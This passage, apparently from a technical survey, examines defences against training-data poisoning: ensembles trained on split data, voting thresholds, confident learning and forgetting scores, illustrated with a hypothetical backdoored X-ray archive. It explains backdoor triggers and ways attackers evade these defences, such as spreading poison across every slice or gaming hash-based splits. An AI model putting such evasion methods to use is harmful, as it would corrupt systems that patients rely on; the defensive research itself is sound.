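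In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) kept the poison out of most members' training data by splitting the data by time. They worked with sensors that learn normal web server traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns it as normal and ignores it later. The traffic is unlabelled, so the method relies entirely on the members' votes to find attacks.

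They cut the traffic into consecutive slices and trained a small sensor, called a micro-model, on each. They expected any particular attack to last a short time and so to affect only a few micro-models. Each micro-model $i$ gives a packet $P$ a label $L_i$, which is 0 if the packet looks normal to it and 1 if it looks abnormal. The packet's score is

$$\mathrm{SCORE}(P) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

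The weights $w_i$ are equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. Weighting by packet count worked slightly better. Packets that score above a threshold $V$ are treated as abnormal, and the final sensor trains only on the rest.

For equal weights, the researchers require that

$$1 - V > N_p$$

where $N_p$ is the largest share of micro-models that any one attack poisons. The poisoned micro-models vote "normal", so even if every other micro-model votes "abnormal", the attack's score is only $1 - N_p$. That has to exceed $V$ for the attack to be removed. With 100 micro-models and $V = 0.35$, an attack present in 30 slices can score up to 0.70 and be caught. An attack present in 70 slices can score at most 0.30 and will stay in the data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the clean micro-models must also recognise the attack as abnormal.

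The researchers had about 500 hours of traffic from three university servers. They trained the micro-models on the first 300 hours and used them to clean the next 100, so no micro-model classified a packet it had trained on. They used the last 100 hours for testing. Slices of 3 to 5 hours gave usable micro-models, and 3 hours worked best overall. Longer slices produce fewer micro-models, and very short ones may contain too little traffic to learn from. The false-positive rate rose when the researchers used only some of their 100 micro-models.

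The experiments used two sensors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram stores the short byte sequences found in normal packets and raises an alarm when too many of a packet's sequences are new. Payl compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet with how often it occurs in normal traffic. The rates below describe how the finished sensors performed on later traffic, not the share of poisoned training packets that the vote caught.

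| Sensor | Server | Attacks detected, uncleaned training data | Attacks detected, cleaned training data | False alarms, uncleaned | False alarms, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
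| Payl | lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram's improvement is striking, but its evaluation had two limitations. The researchers chose $V$ to maximise detection of known attacks, which a defender facing unknown attacks cannot do. The traffic also contained few attacks, mostly variants aimed at one type of forum software. On the busiest server, 99 of about 775,000 packets were attacks, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.10% means nearly 800 false alarms.

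Cretu and colleagues then deliberately violated their own assumption by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Every micro-model had learned the attack as normal, so $N_p$ was 1 and no threshold could satisfy the condition.

A disguised attack did much less damage. The researchers used a program that encodes the same malicious code differently each time, and put 20 versions into every slice and 100 more into the data to be cleaned. Every micro-model still marked all 100 as abnormal, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new. Training on one poisoned sample makes a member more likely to accept another only through the features the two share. A backdoor attacker can't vary everything, since the poisoned samples must share a trigger for the model to learn it.

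In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (2010), Ciocarlie (who published the earlier paper under the name Cretu) suggests a partial remedy for attacks that persist through every slice. The defender would send a small random selection of training packets to a slow, heavily monitored copy of the server, and rebuild the micro-models if any of those packets turned out to be an attack. She left testing this to future work. For the X-ray archive, a radiologist could read a random selection of films, but with 250 altered films in a million, a selection of 1,000 would probably contain none.

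### Splitting the X-ray archive

Suppose the defender randomly splits the archive into 50 parts of 20,000 films each. Each part receives about 5 of the 250 altered films. An altered film has a 98% chance of landing outside any given part, so the chance that a part contains none is $0.98^{250}$, or about 0.6%. All 50 members therefore probably train on some poison.

Splitting the data into more parts would leave more of them clean, but the defender would need over 360 parts to expect half of them to have no altered films. Each member would then have fewer than 2,800 films to learn from.

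A contaminated member may still be usable for detection if five altered films are too few for it to learn the backdoor. A random split cuts the number of altered films per member from 250 to 5 but leaves their share of the training data at 0.025%. If learning the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, almost every member would be usable. If it depends on their share, as in Seddik and Seddik's idealised model, a random split would protect the members much less. Neither result comes from X-rays, so a defender would have to plant a backdoor deliberately to test which applies.

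If all the altered films come from one hospital, splitting by hospital means that only that hospital's member trains on them. The procedure excludes that member when evaluating its own hospital's films, so the 49 members that evaluate an altered film have trained only on unaltered ones.

Like testing by source, splitting by hospital works only if the provenance records are reliable and the attacker has not spread the poison across the hospitals. If the poison is spread across them, the defender gets the disadvantages of splitting without the benefit.

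The main disadvantage is that hospitals' labels can differ for legitimate reasons. Suppose that one hospital treats mostly cancer patients, and its radiologists attribute a type of shadow to radiotherapy that other hospitals would record as pneumonia. Members trained on the other hospitals' films would then contradict many of its correct labels. If this affected 5% of that hospital's films, the vote would flag 1,000 clean films there, four times the number of altered films in the whole archive.

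Cretu and colleagues measured a similar effect between their three servers. They let a server with a poisoned model remove anything that the other two classed as abnormal. This raised the average share of attacks detected from around 50% to 100%. But it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.24% on one server and from 0.27% to 0.71% on another, because traffic that is normal for one site can look abnormal at another. Rechecking individual packets avoided the increase, but on the busiest server it took 33 minutes instead of 14 seconds.

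A random split has much less of this problem because each part contains films from every hospital. Its members may still contradict labels from an unusual hospital, since only about 2% of their training films come from there. Both kinds of split also leave each member with only 20,000 films, so a condition found in one film in 10,000 would appear about twice in a random part. Members trained on so few examples of a disease will contradict correct labels for it, and the defender may delete the rarest diagnoses, much as Brodley and Friedl's filter deleted the fires.

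The defender can give each member more data by training it on all parts but one, as in cross-validation. The table below shows the compute each arrangement needs as a multiple of one ordinary training run on the full archive, assuming that compute is proportional to the number of films and that every member makes the same number of passes over its data.

| Split | Each member trains on | Films per member | Altered films seen by each judge of an altered film | Held-out predictions per film | Training cost |
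|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One part | 20,000 | About 5 | 49 | 1 run |
| Random | The other 49 parts | 980,000 | About 245 | 1 | 49 runs |
| By hospital | One hospital | 20,000 | 0 | 49 | 1 run |
| By hospital | The other 49 hospitals | 980,000 | 0 | 1 | 49 runs |

A model trained on the other 49 hospitals is the best one for checking a film from the poisoned hospital, because it has seen no altered films and has learned from a wide variety of patients and scanners. But training such a model for each of the 50 hospitals takes 49 times as much compute as an ordinary training run, and gives only one prediction per film. If the data is instead split into 50 random parts, training on the other 49 takes the same compute and is close to useless against this attack, because each model has seen nearly all the altered films.

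Grouping the hospitals is a compromise. With ten groups of five hospitals, each member trains on 100,000 films, nine of the ten members are clean, and training all ten still takes about as much compute as one run on all the films.

Training the final model adds one more run to each of these totals, and the predictions also take compute. With one part per member, the members make 49 million predictions in total. If one prediction takes a third as much compute as one training step on the same film, and training makes 30 passes over the data, the predictions add about half a run. For comparison, Brodley and Friedl's arrangement of four parts and three algorithms takes as much compute as nine runs if all three algorithms need the same amount.

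*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) splits the data by a hash of each sample's contents, so adding a poisoned sample doesn't move the others to different parts. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) also uses hashing and fixes the random seed, so that a defender can repeat the training exactly. Unless the hash includes a secret key, anyone who knows the rule can make tiny changes to a film until it lands in a chosen part, which would take about 50 attempts here.

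The 2021 paper trains members only on parts with at least $m/6t$ samples, for $m$ samples in $t$ parts. For the archive, that is about 3,300 films. Random parts would easily meet this minimum. The rule would matter more if the archive were split by source and some sources were small clinics.

### Sending the riskiest samples to one member

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, try to concentrate the poison in one member without using provenance. Their method estimates how risky each sample is and uses the estimates to decide which member trains on it, without flagging or removing any samples. The finished ensemble classifies new inputs by majority vote.

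The risk estimate combines three indicators, which measure a sample's distance from the boundary between the two classes, from neighbours with the same and the opposite label, and from the centre of each class. A sample's risk level is the number of indicators that mark it as risky. The defender can spread the risky samples evenly across the ensemble's members or send all those at the highest level to a single member, called a sink.

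The tests used ensembles of 3 to 33 members on a set of spam emails, after an attacker had flipped between 2% and 11% of the labels so that the classifier would miss more spam. On average, the sink raised recall, the share of spam that the classifier catches, by 0.020 over a single undefended model. An ensemble that assigned samples by hash raised it by 0.014. Choosing where samples go therefore added about 0.006, or about six more catches per thousand spam emails.

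The average hides a large difference between mild and severe attacks. With at least 6% of the labels flipped, the sink improved recall by 0.047. With 5% or less flipped, the risk-based ensembles as a group did slightly worse than a single model. The altered X-rays are 0.025% of the archive, a far smaller share than in any of these tests.

The indicators also suited the attacks unusually well. One attack flipped the labels of the samples nearest to a linear boundary, and one indicator measured distance to such a boundary. The other attack chose samples by their distance from the centre of the opposite class, and another indicator includes that distance. Bena and colleagues also set the indicators' cut-offs separately for each attack, whereas a real defender would not know which attack to expect.

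A version of routing given the exact list of flipped labels shows the most that routing could achieve. Its sink reached an average recall of 0.845 on the spam data, compared with 0.804 for the undefended model. Removing the flipped samples gave 0.874, so a defender who can identify the poison well enough to route it would do better to remove it.

On a second dataset, which describes molecules that do or don't smell of musk, the ensembles did worse than the undefended model even with perfect information. Their recall was 0.722, compared with 0.793 for the undefended model and 0.841 after removing the flipped samples. There were only about 1,500 training samples, and the flipped ones lay close together, so routing them to one member left the others with little data from that region. On the spam data, the sink worked best with 9 or 15 members, depending on the attack, and got worse with more.

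### Other ways to make members differ

The table below compares the main ways of building an ensemble, assuming 50 members where the number matters. The middle columns are based on which data the members share, not on measured detection rates.

| How members differ | Poison that most members avoid | Poison that members still share | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random separate parts | Attacks with fewer poisoned samples than parts | Larger attacks, in diluted form | 1 run |
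| Full-size bootstrap samples | Almost none | Any attack with more than a few samples | 50 runs |
| Sources | Attacks through a few sources | Attacks spread across the sources | 1 run |
| Time periods | Short attacks | Attacks that continue throughout | 1 run |
| Algorithms or architectures | Poison that only a few designs learn | Backdoors that are easy for any design | 1 run per design |
| Vendors | Poison in the defender's own data | Poison in public data or pretrained models that the vendors use | None for the buyer |
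| Dropout in one network | None | All of it | 1 run |

A bootstrap sample is a random selection in which the same item can occur more than once. If the defender draws a million films this way from the archive, about 63% of its films will appear in the selection, including about 158 of the altered ones. About 37% of members will not train on a given film, but they will train on many other films altered in a similar way. Smaller selections work better. A selection of 20,000 films would contain about 5 altered films, as a random part does, and because selections can overlap, the defender could have more than 50 members. Goldblum and colleagues describe voting methods that use separate parts and others that use random subsamples, and note that these methods rely on the poisoned samples being few compared with the whole dataset.

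If all 250 poisoned films in the X-ray attack came from one weekend, splitting the archive by month would leave all the other months clean. But hospitals replace scanners and change their labelling practices over the years, so ensemble members trained on old films may contradict correct labels on new ones.

Classifiers bought from other vendors were probably not trained on the hospitals' films, and the hospitals can run them on the whole archive without training anything. The classifiers' independence from one another is harder to establish, because two vendors may have trained on the same public collection of chest X-rays without telling their customers.

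Dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, can imitate an ensemble with only one training run. If the defender leaves it on during prediction and runs the same film through the network 50 times, the predictions vary a little, and each can count as a member's vote. However, all 50 votes come from the same parameters, trained on all the data, including the film being judged. The variation can indicate that the network is uncertain about a film, but it will not reveal a backdoor the network has learned thoroughly, since the network may predict "normal" with very high confidence whenever the square is present.

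Sharing a pretrained model can undo the benefit of a careful split. Twenty thousand films may be too few to train a large network from scratch, so a defender would probably start every member from a network already trained on other images. If that network contains a planted backdoor that survives further training and responds to the same square, all 50 members may accept the false labels, however the films are divided. If the defender instead started ten members from each of five unrelated networks, a backdoor in one of them would affect only ten votes. Members can also share labeling errors. If one program extracted the diagnoses from written reports at all 50 hospitals, its mistakes would reach every member, and the vote would tend to confirm them.

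## Setting the threshold and deciding what to do with flagged samples

The defender has to combine the members' held-out predictions into one score per sample, choose a threshold for flagging, and decide what to do with the flagged samples. Most research on these choices concerns accidental labelling mistakes, which can affect several per cent of a dataset. Poison may affect only a few samples in ten thousand, and a threshold that works well for mistakes can then produce almost nothing but false alarms.

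### Scores of disagreement

Suppose $M$ held-out members judge film $i$, which has the recorded label $y_i$. Member $k$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_k(c \mid x_i)$ and votes for the class with the highest probability. If $v_i(c)$ is the share of votes for class $c$, three common scores are

$$s_i = 1 - v_i(y_i), \qquad H_i = -\sum_c v_i(c)\log_2 v_i(c), \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k(y_i \mid x_i)$$

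Held-out voting scores each sample by $s_i$, the share of members that reject its label. Vote entropy, $H_i$, measures how much the members disagree with one another. With two classes, it is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average probability the members give to the label, $q_i$, is suspicious when low.

The table shows these scores for four invented films, all labelled "normal" and judged by 49 members.

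| Members' predictions | Share rejecting the label | Vote entropy | Average probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict normal, with probability 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| All predict pneumonia, with probability 95% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All predict pneumonia, with probability 55% | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 25 predict pneumonia and 24 normal, each with probability 55% | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Vote entropy ignores the recorded label, so it is zero whenever the members all agree with one another, even if they all contradict the label. It is therefore a poor score for dirty-label poison, where members that have not learned the backdoor should do exactly that. It is better suited to finding ambiguous films. Unlike the share of votes, the average probability separates confident rejections from hesitant ones, but it depends on how reliable the members' probabilities are.

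Entropy can also be calculated from a single model's probabilities, and it is high when the model is unsure. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked entropy during training. It fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but it could not reliably separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that were hard to classify. The paper therefore also tracks whether the model's predictions match the recorded label throughout training.

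Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many scores for finding wrong labels in image and tabular data. The most reliable score averaged a model's probabilities over every pass through the training data, then measured how far the strongest competing class was ahead of the recorded label. Most methods did better with predictions from a model that was training on the samples it judged than with held-out predictions.

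That works for accidental labelling errors because a network usually learns the common pattern before it memorises the exceptions, so its early predictions differ from the wrong label. Relying on it for backdoors is risky. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, so the early predictions may already match the false label.

### A separate threshold for each class

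A single cut-off treats all classes alike, even though a model may be confident about one class and hesitant about another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a threshold for each class from the data. For class $j$, it is the average held-out probability of $j$ among the samples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of samples with the recorded label $j$. If a sample has a different label but its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$, the method counts it as probably belonging to $j$. If a sample passes the thresholds of several classes, the method picks the most probable one.

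Suppose the model gives films labelled "normal" an average probability of 0.90 of being normal, but gives films labelled "pneumonia" an average probability of only 0.60 of being pneumonia. The method flags a film labelled "normal" with a 0.65 probability of pneumonia, because it exceeds the 0.60 threshold for pneumonia. It keeps a film labelled "pneumonia" with a 0.70 probability of being normal, because that falls short of the 0.90 threshold for normal, although a simple vote would have flagged it. The method thus partly protects a class that the model recognises badly.

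The confident joint is a table that counts the samples for each pair of recorded label and apparent class. The defender can flag every sample where the two differ, or use the table to estimate the number of errors in each class and flag that many samples, starting with those that have the lowest probability for their recorded label. The method accepts held-out probabilities from any model, including the average probabilities of an ensemble.

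Northcutt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they switched 20% of the labels, flagging directly from the confident joint found 86% to 88% of the switched labels, and 67% to 70% of the flagged samples had switched labels. They also applied a version of the method to ImageNet, a much larger set, without adding any errors. People checked 500 of the flagged images and found a problem with 58% of them. Some had the wrong label, some showed several objects, and some belonged to classes that overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile".

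The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds label errors exactly. One condition is that errors in the predicted probabilities never move them across a threshold. When this fails, according to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), either the probability of the true class falls below its threshold and the method misses the sample, or the probability of another class passes its own threshold and the method may count the sample in that class.

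The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. A backdoor breaks this assumption, because a pneumonia film with the white square always has the wrong label and one without it almost never does. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though the method may still flag the poisoned films if the ensemble members classify them as pneumonia.

### Majority and consensus

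With plain votes, a majority rule flags a sample when more than half the members reject its label, and a consensus rule flags it only when all of them do. Suppose five members each reject a correct label 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chances that the two rules flag a clean sample are

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{5-j} \approx 0.9\%, \qquad P_{\text{consensus}} = 0.1^5 = 0.001\%$$

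Among a million clean films, the majority rule would flag about 8,600 and the consensus rule about 10.

The consensus rule misses far more false labels than the majority rule, because it keeps a sample if even one member accepts its label. If each of five members accepts a false label 10% of the time, again independently, the consensus rule misses $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, of the false labels, while the majority rule misses about 0.9%. With 49 such members, the consensus rule would miss more than 99%, so a large ensemble needs a threshold somewhere between a bare majority and unanimity.

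Real members do not err independently, which can greatly increase the number of clean films flagged. Suppose 10% of the clean films in the example are hard to read, and each member rejects the correct label on 90% of those and about 1% of the others. Each member's overall error rate is still 10%, but the majority rule now flags 9.9% of the clean films, barely fewer than a single member would. The consensus rule flags 5.9%, or about 59,000 in a million films, instead of the 10 expected if errors were independent.

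Neither rule helps if all the members have learned the backdoor.

Brodley and Friedl measured both rules with their three algorithms. These are the results when labels in the easily confused classes had a 20% chance of being switched:

| Dataset | Majority: clean samples flagged | Majority: switched labels missed | Consensus: clean samples flagged | Consensus: switched labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
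| Land cover | 20% | 18% | 7% | 42% |
| Credit applications | 25% | 32% | 7% | 59% |
| Country roads | 30% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Outdoor scenes | 8% | 18% | 1% | 33% |
| Bush fires | 36% | 21% | 21% | 36% |

The trade-off is as expected, but the error rates are much higher than the example that assumes independence would suggest. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus rule when data are scarce and the majority rule when they are abundant. On average, the majority rule produced better final classifiers in their tests, which suggests that keeping bad samples did more harm than losing good ones.

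A medical archive of a million films may include only a hundred of some rare condition. A defender could use the majority rule for common diagnoses and the consensus rule for rare ones, but this would give an attacker a reason to hide poisoned samples among the rare diagnoses.

### Why most flagged samples are clean

Let $\pi$ be the share of samples that are poisoned, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

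$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the X-ray archive, a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 247 poisoned films and 10,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 2.4%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Only a lower false-positive rate helps:

| False-positive rate | Clean films flagged | Precision at 99% detection |
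|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 71% |

A precision of 50% therefore requires a false-positive rate of about 0.025%, or one clean film in 4,000. The tests on mislabelled data had far higher false-positive rates. Confident learning's precision on CIFAR-10 was as high as 67% because a fifth of the labels there were wrong. That precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 11%, which would mean flagging more than 100,000 clean films in the X-ray archive.

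Checking that a detector meets such a low rate is also hard. A defender who finds no false alarms among $n$ trusted films can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$, so establishing a rate below 0.025% would require about 12,000 trusted films with no false alarms.

Honest labelling mistakes limit precision for poison even when the ensemble detects wrong labels perfectly. If radiologists or clerks had mislabelled 1% of the films, a detector that flagged every wrong label and nothing else would flag about 10,000 honest mistakes along with the 250 poisoned films, so its precision for poison would again be 2.4%. The defender would probably be glad to correct the mistakes, but would still have to pick out the poisoned films.

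### Ranking when reviewers have limited time

Reviewing each film takes a radiologist's time, so a defender with a fixed budget can sort the films by score and send only the top ones for review. The budget then sets the threshold, and the method's usefulness depends on how many poisoned films are near the top of the list.

Limited review capacity can change which of two detectors is better. Suppose radiologists can review 1,000 films. Detector A finds 99% of the poisoned films with a false-positive rate of 1%, but its scores do not separate the poisoned films it flags from the clean ones, so the 1,000 reviewed films would include about 24 poisoned ones. Detector B finds 60% of the poisoned films with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 150 poisoned and 500 clean films, and the radiologists can review all of them. Detector B is better here, even though it misses 100 poisoned films.

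The share of votes ranks films poorly at the top, because every film that all members reject gets the same score. The average probability can break these ties.

To compare detectors fairly, Pickler and colleagues have each one flag exactly as many samples as there are wrong labels in the dataset. Every wrong label a detector misses then corresponds to a correct one it flags, so precision and detection rate are equal. This suits a benchmark, where the researchers know the number of wrong labels, but a defender does not know how many samples an attacker has poisoned.

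Reviewers can find some of the poisoned films individually and use what they have in common to find the rest. Even at 2.4% precision, poisoned films are almost 100 times as common among the flagged films as in the whole archive. If a radiologist finds 24 pneumonia films labelled "normal", all with a white square in the same corner, a programmer can search the archive for other films with that square.

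Counting flags by hospital can reveal an attack before anyone examines a film. With a 1% false-positive rate, a hospital that sent 20,000 clean films would have about 200 flags, while the hospital that sent all the altered films would have about 445. That excess would be obvious if false alarms were random, because the count at a clean hospital would usually be within 30 of 200. But false alarms also depend on how each hospital labels its films, so the cancer hospital whose radiologists label shadows differently might have 1,000 flags or more and be investigated first. And if the attacker had spread the altered films evenly, each hospital would have only five extra flags, too few to notice.

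### Deleting, relabelling and reviewing

Low precision matters less if the defender deletes the flagged films. Deleting 10,000 clean films from a million to remove 247 poisoned ones may be worthwhile, since it leaves only two or three poisoned films and 99% of the clean ones. The harm falls mainly on unusual cases. If the members' predictions contradict the correct label on 60 of the archive's 100 films of a rare condition, deletion removes most of what the final model could have learned about it.

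Deletion can also change the balance between classes. After removing flagged samples, Northcutt and colleagues give more weight to the remaining samples in classes that lost many. In their ImageNet tests, they could remove up to about 10% of the training images and still improve accuracy moderately. Weighting by class does not help a rare group within a class, however, because the extra weight goes to all the class's remaining samples.

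Automatic relabelling replaces the recorded label with the ensemble's prediction. It keeps the images, but turns every false alarm into a new error. With two classes and the detector above, relabelling would correct about 247 poisoned films and mislabel 10,000 clean ones, or about 40 new errors for each correction. Relabelling makes much more sense after a radiologist has confirmed the diagnosis. The corrected films might also protect the model, because it would train on hundreds of films that contain the square but are labelled "pneumonia", contrary to the attacker's rule. This is an inference from how training works, and a defender would need to test it.

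The defender can also discard the label and keep the image. Pickler and colleagues describe methods that treat flagged samples as unlabelled and use them to learn what images look like in general. This preserves some of the value of a film that is unusual but correctly labelled.

Down-weighting keeps both the image and the label but multiplies the sample's loss by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Both rare, correct films and poisoned ones therefore keep some influence. A weight of 0.1 reduces the influence of 250 altered films to roughly that of 25, but the model may still learn the backdoor given enough passes through the data.

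Quarantine means leaving the flagged films out of training but keeping them, along with their provenance and scores. It has the same effect as deletion on the model being trained, but the hospital can return films to the training set if they turn out to be good, and investigators keep the evidence of an attack. The defender can also check the quarantined films before training. If they include half of all the films of children, the threshold probably needs to change.

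Of these options, only human review adds new information about the diagnosis. But if a film is clean-label poison, a radiologist would confirm its label and might return it to the training set. A correct label is therefore not enough reason to release a film from quarantine, particularly if other flagged films share its source or a visible mark.

### When removing poison harms small groups

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the conflict between removing suspicious samples and protecting small groups. Some training methods try to raise accuracy on small groups, without knowing who belongs to them, by giving more influence to samples that are hard for the model to learn. Many defences against poisoning remove much the same samples.

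The researchers used two image datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, and its smallest group is water birds on land backgrounds. CelebA has 162,770 training images of faces labeled blond or not blond, and its smallest group is blond men. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training set for the dirty-label backdoor and clean-label targeted attacks, and 2% for the attack meant to lower accuracy on one group. They ran each experiment three times.

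They first tested Just Train Twice, which trains one model, collects the samples it gets wrong, and repeats those samples more often when training a second model. On Waterbirds with the backdoor added, the method selected 94.6% of the smallest group and 98.5% of the poisoned samples, but only 5.0% of the large groups. On CelebA, the backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating poisoned samples. On Waterbirds, the same change reduced the rate from 20.4% to 0.5%.

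They then tested a defence called EPIc, which repeatedly removes samples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of other samples. It removed nearly all the poison, along with most of the smallest group. To measure the damage, the researchers compared it with a version that they prevented from removing any samples from small groups:

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, small groups spared | Worst-group accuracy, EPIc as designed | Overall accuracy, small groups spared | Overall accuracy, EPIc as designed |
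|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. On CelebA, it fell by 14 percentage points while overall accuracy did not fall, so a defender who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the harm. The Waterbirds differences are less certain because results varied by several points between runs. The CelebA tests of EPIc also used a random tenth of the images.

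Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. A defence strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the small group for the other method to help, and a milder defence left poison that the other method amplified.

The paper also includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, poison made by flipping the labels of samples from the group the model finds easiest will very probably have a higher loss than samples from a legitimate small group. The assumptions are demanding, because a probability of 95% requires the spread of the model's probabilities within each group to be less than about 8% of the gap between the groups' averages.

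Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that a method which amplifies high-loss samples cannot pick out the small group without also picking out the poison. Under the theorem, a well-placed threshold could still remove the poison and spare the small group if the poison has the highest loss. The evidence that defences harm small groups therefore comes from the experiments, which tested defences that treat poison as unusual or hard to learn. The experiments did not test a held-out voting ensemble, but voting carries a similar risk because members often contradict correct labels on cases they have rarely seen.

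Some other defences compare the training data with a small trusted set. The researchers suggest that these defences might do less harm if the trusted set included enough samples from every group, but they note that such a set may be hard to collect without including poison.

### Using forgetting to tell mistakes from rare cases

Second-split forgetting, the method from *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tries to avoid this harm by recording how soon a model forgets each sample. The model trains on one half of the data, $A$, until it classifies every sample there correctly, and then only on the other half, $B$. A sample's forgetting time is the first pass through $B$ after which the model never again predicts the sample's recorded label:

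$$\text{forgetting time}_i = \min\{\,t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \ \text{for all } t \geq t^*\,\}$$

The model soon forgets a mislabelled pneumonia film, because $B$ contains many correctly labelled ones, but a rare, correctly labelled film has few similar films in $B$ to push the model away from its label. To score the whole archive, the defender would also have to train on $B$ first and then on $A$. Together, the two orderings take about as much compute as two ordinary training runs.

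One experiment used classes made up of subgroups of 32 to 500 images. The model took longer to learn the smaller subgroups, but forgetting time depended little on subgroup size. This makes forgetting time more useful to a defender, since a score based on slow learning would flag small groups.

Forgetting time's advantage in finding wrong labels is less clear than the paper's summary implies. The researchers gave 10% of samples random wrong labels and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a mislabelled sample ranks as more suspicious than a correct one. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time scored 0.938, above the time taken to learn a sample (0.740) but slightly below the model's average confidence in the label during training (0.947). On CIFAR-100, forgetting time scored 0.865, below the share of training passes in which the model predicted the label (0.899). A ranking that combined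 learning and forgetting times scored higher than either alone, with 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100.

Forgetting time has a clearer benefit when the defender deletes samples. Removing the samples that CIFAR-10 models learned last reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, probably because many were rare and useful. Removing the samples that models forgot first improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and still did less harm than random removal when the researchers had added no wrong labels.

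The method is sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In the second stage, the model may forget nothing if the rate is very low, or everything if it is very high. Backdoors pose a different problem, because a random split would put about half the altered films in $B$, where they would keep reinforcing the backdoor. The experiments used only random labelling errors.

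*T-MARS* (2023) applied second-split forgetting to captioned web images, which have no classes to forget, by tracking how well the model matches each image to its caption during the second stage. The data chosen for that stage directly affected which samples the model forgot. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) groups second-split forgetting with other methods that follow a model during training, and points out that these methods need a full training run for each task. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) presents a benchmark that tests 13 scoring methods separately on mislabelled, out-of-place and atypical samples, so a method cannot score well by lumping them together.

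Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, examined whether forgetting is a stable property of a sample. They fine-tuned two types of image network on retinal scans and bird photographs and recorded, after every pass, which training images each network classified correctly. Each image's forgetting rate correlated only moderately between repeated runs, at 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, the correlation was 0.45 or 0.59 between runs of the same type of network, depending on the type, but only 0.30 between runs of different types. They measured forgetting within a single training run, not after a switch to a second half, and did not test whether it identifies wrong labels. The results still give a defender reason to average forgetting scores over several runs and more than one type of network before deleting a film.

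## How the detectors have done against backdoor attacks that change labels

In a dirty-label attack, a model that has not learned the backdoor's trigger tends to predict labels that differ from the false ones, while a model that has learned it tends to fit the false labels unusually easily. Detectors that look for disagreement fail if their models have learned the trigger, and detectors that look for an easy fit fail if their models have not.

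### When members contradict the false label and when they accept it

In the favourable case, all the altered films in the X-ray archive come from one hospital and the defender has split the archive by hospital. The 49 members that score an altered film have then never trained on the white square, so their predictions depend on the lungs. If each predicts pneumonia for 90% of the altered films, those films score about 0.90 on average. If clean films average 0.05, the altered films rank far above most of them.

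In the unfavourable case, the defender splits the archive at random, each part contains about five altered films, and five are enough to teach a member the backdoor. Every member then associates the square with normal films. If each predicts "normal" for 98% of films with the square, the altered films score about 0.02, below the average for clean films. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring films will delete clean films and keep the altered ones.

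Real ensembles may fall between these cases. If a share $c$ of the judges has learned the trigger, the average score of an altered film is

$$\bar s = (1-c)\,r_0 + c\,r_1$$

where $r_0$ is how often a member without the backdoor rejects the false label and $r_1$ is how often a member with it does. With the invented rates above, $r_0 = 0.90$ and $r_1 = 0.02$:

| Share of judges that learned the trigger | Average score of an altered film |
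|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
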